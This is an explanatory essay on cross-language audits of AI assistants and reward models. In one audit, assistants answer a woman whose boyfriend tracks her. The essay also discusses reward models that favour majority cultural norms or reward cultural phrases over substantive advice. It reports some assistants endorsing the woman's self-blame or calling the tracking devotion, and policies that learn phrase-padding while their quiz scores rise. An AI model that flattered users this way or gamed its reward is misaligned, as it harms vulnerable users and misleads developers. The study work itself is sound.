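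Some systems refused readily but did little to help the woman see what was happening, while others did the opposite. In the five systems that varied, the assistant endorsed her self-blame or described the tracking as devotion in 49 per cent of Hindi and Chinese responses, compared with 10 per cent in English. Human coders did not separately check this measure, so it is less certain than the others.

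The boyfriend's stated reason affected how often the five systems recognised the tracking as control, and the effect depended on the language:

| Language | "Keep me safe" | An ex cheated on him | Affection only | Jealousy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 70% | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| English | 61% | 54% | 64% | 59% |
| Catalan | 84% | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| Russian | 86% | 86% | 86% | 83% |
| French | 74% | 71% | 66% | 81% |
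| Arabic | 73% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Spanish | 84% | 67% | 69% | 79% |
| Hindi | 83% | 40% | 53% | 57% |
| Chinese | 70% | 63% | 60% | 56% |

In Hindi, the systems identified the boyfriend's behaviour as controlling 83 per cent of the time when he said he wanted to keep her safe, but only 40 per cent of the time when he said an ex had cheated on him. The difference in Arabic was smaller but in the same direction. In English, Catalan and Russian, the reason he gave made no reliable difference. Each percentage is based on only 70 responses, from five systems that each answered the same message several times, so the smaller differences mean little.

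Chang and colleagues suggest that the systems recognise "for your own good" as an excuse more easily because feminist writing has long criticised it. The story about the ex presents him as the one who was hurt and draws attention away from her freedom. They also conjecture that an excuse works best in a language whose speakers often hear it. The systems may have learned only which words tend to occur together in each language.

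Perhaps surprisingly, when the woman added that he couldn't eat or sleep and that this frightened her, refusals rose from 48 to 56 per cent and recognition from 65 to 73 per cent, with no reliable difference between languages.

The mother's message could contain a similar appeal for sympathy, such as "he's only ashamed because of what people are saying". The study did not test honour as an excuse, or family members other than a partner. It used one scripted message and did not continue the conversation.

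The audit also cannot show that reward models caused the differences, because the researchers tested finished assistants without examining how they worked inside. The causes could include the original training text, the fine-tuning examples, the reward model or a separate safety filter. A developer with access to the reward model could have it score the same refusal and the same letter in each language. If it scores the refusal higher in English but the letter higher in Hindi, the reward model is at least part of the problem. If it ranks them correctly in both, the developer has to look for another cause.

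The harm limit should therefore cover the person asking. Developers should test it in each language, because an average across languages would hide the Chinese result. They should also score recognition separately from refusal, because a bare "I can't help with that" does not help the mother.

One can object that she is an adult who asked for a note, and that refusing treats her as incapable of deciding. Chang and colleagues answer that a protective reply affirms her right to decide, including her right to reject the assistant's view of her situation. This only partly answers the objection, since the assistant still won't do what she asked. But she can write the note herself, while a persuasive note from the assistant would support her confinement. The assistant should refuse because of the confinement, not because she wants to apologise or mentions honour. Otherwise it would also refuse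 a mother who wants to apologise to her son after an ordinary quarrel.

### A larger population's view replaces a local norm

Chang and colleagues concede that giving every language the protection English receives would also spread an English-speaking standard. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for protecting someone from coercion, but it is much harder to justify when the standard determines whether a man should ignore an insult or ask an elder for help.

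A reward model can impose one group's norms on others without anyone intending it. Pooled training favours the larger group, and SCPO, Oh and colleagues' method, shrinks the labels that most strongly contradict a general reward model. The language model may also have favoured that group from the start. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight language models an international questionnaire that compares national cultures on a few numerical dimensions. When the prompt named no culture, most of the models gave answers closest to those of the United States. Naming a culture moved seven of the eight closer to it, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

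Naming the user's town may move a reward model's prediction closer to local opinion but still leave a large gap. Suppose 65 per cent of people in the town prefer the elder reply to ignoring the insult, and the model predicts 20 per cent when no town is named. If naming the town raises the prediction to 35 per cent, 30 points of the original 45-point gap remain. A developer who tested only whether the prediction moved in the right direction would call this a success.

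The larger population can also determine what the model treats as an insult. Uysal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a third of Turkish participants, but only 4 per cent of Americans, considered a false accusation extremely insulting. About a third of Americans, but only 6 per cent of Turkish participants, said the same of attacks on a person's ideas and beliefs. If the neighbour had falsely accused the user's mother of cheating a shopkeeper, a model trained mostly on American labels might treat the accusation as a misunderstanding to clear up.

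The typical symptom is that the same reply ranks first wherever users say they live. The developer can measure the remaining gap with local labels, as in the example, and then fine-tune on those labels at full weight. Simply making the model more sensitive to the town's name could raise the prediction from 35 per cent to 95, well past the target of 65. The system would then treat nearly everyone in the town as holding the majority's view, although 35 per cent don't hold it and still need advice that suits them.

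### Cultural phrases in place of judgment

Suppose the assistant sends the user one of these two replies:

- "In a culture where family honour is sacred, I understand how deeply this wounds you. A man of true honour rises above such words."
- "Ask someone he respects to tell him that he owes your mother an apology, and that he should make it in front of the same neighbours."

The first reply uses a lot of cultural language but only advises him to ignore the insult. The second offers a practical way to repair the injury without mentioning culture or honour. A reward model that has learned to associate cultural phrases with good answers may score the first reply higher.

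Zhang and colleagues found this kind of weakness in seven of the ten reward models they tested on altered answers. In one test item, they rewrote a description of Chinese values to praise individualism instead of collectivism, but kept the references to China. A reward model that relies on such references might hardly lower the answer's score.

A quiz on cultural knowledge may not reveal the problem. When Yuan and colleagues trained policies on a general reward model's scores, the policies' open-ended answers on CultureForest became much worse. But the same policies improved on CulShield, a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge:

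| Policy | CulShield before training | CulShield after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.07 | 76.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.59 | 72.42 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 55.83 | 61.77 |

A developer who relied on the quiz would have missed the decline on CultureForest. The scores don't show its cause, which could be cultural phrases, a preference for politeness, or something else.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B at intervals during training. Its CultureForest score kept falling as training on the general reward continued, so a developer who tested open-ended answers during training could have stopped early. The developer could also count phrases such as "in your culture" and "family honour" at each interval. If these become more common while local readers' ratings stay flat or fall, the policy is probably learning to use the phrases without improving its answers.

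A more direct check is to delete the phrases, which leaves only "rise above it" in the first reply. Local readers can then compare the shortened reply with the original. If the reward model scores the original much higher but the readers rate it no higher, the phrases are raising the reward.

The developer can write training pairs in which both replies contain the same cultural phrases but recommend opposite actions, and other pairs in which the better reply contains no such phrases. People from the community should label both kinds of pairs. Rewarding the policy for explaining its advice in terms of a norm, as Yuan and colleagues did with norm grounding supervision, might also help, but it could teach the policy to recite the norm before giving the same poor advice.
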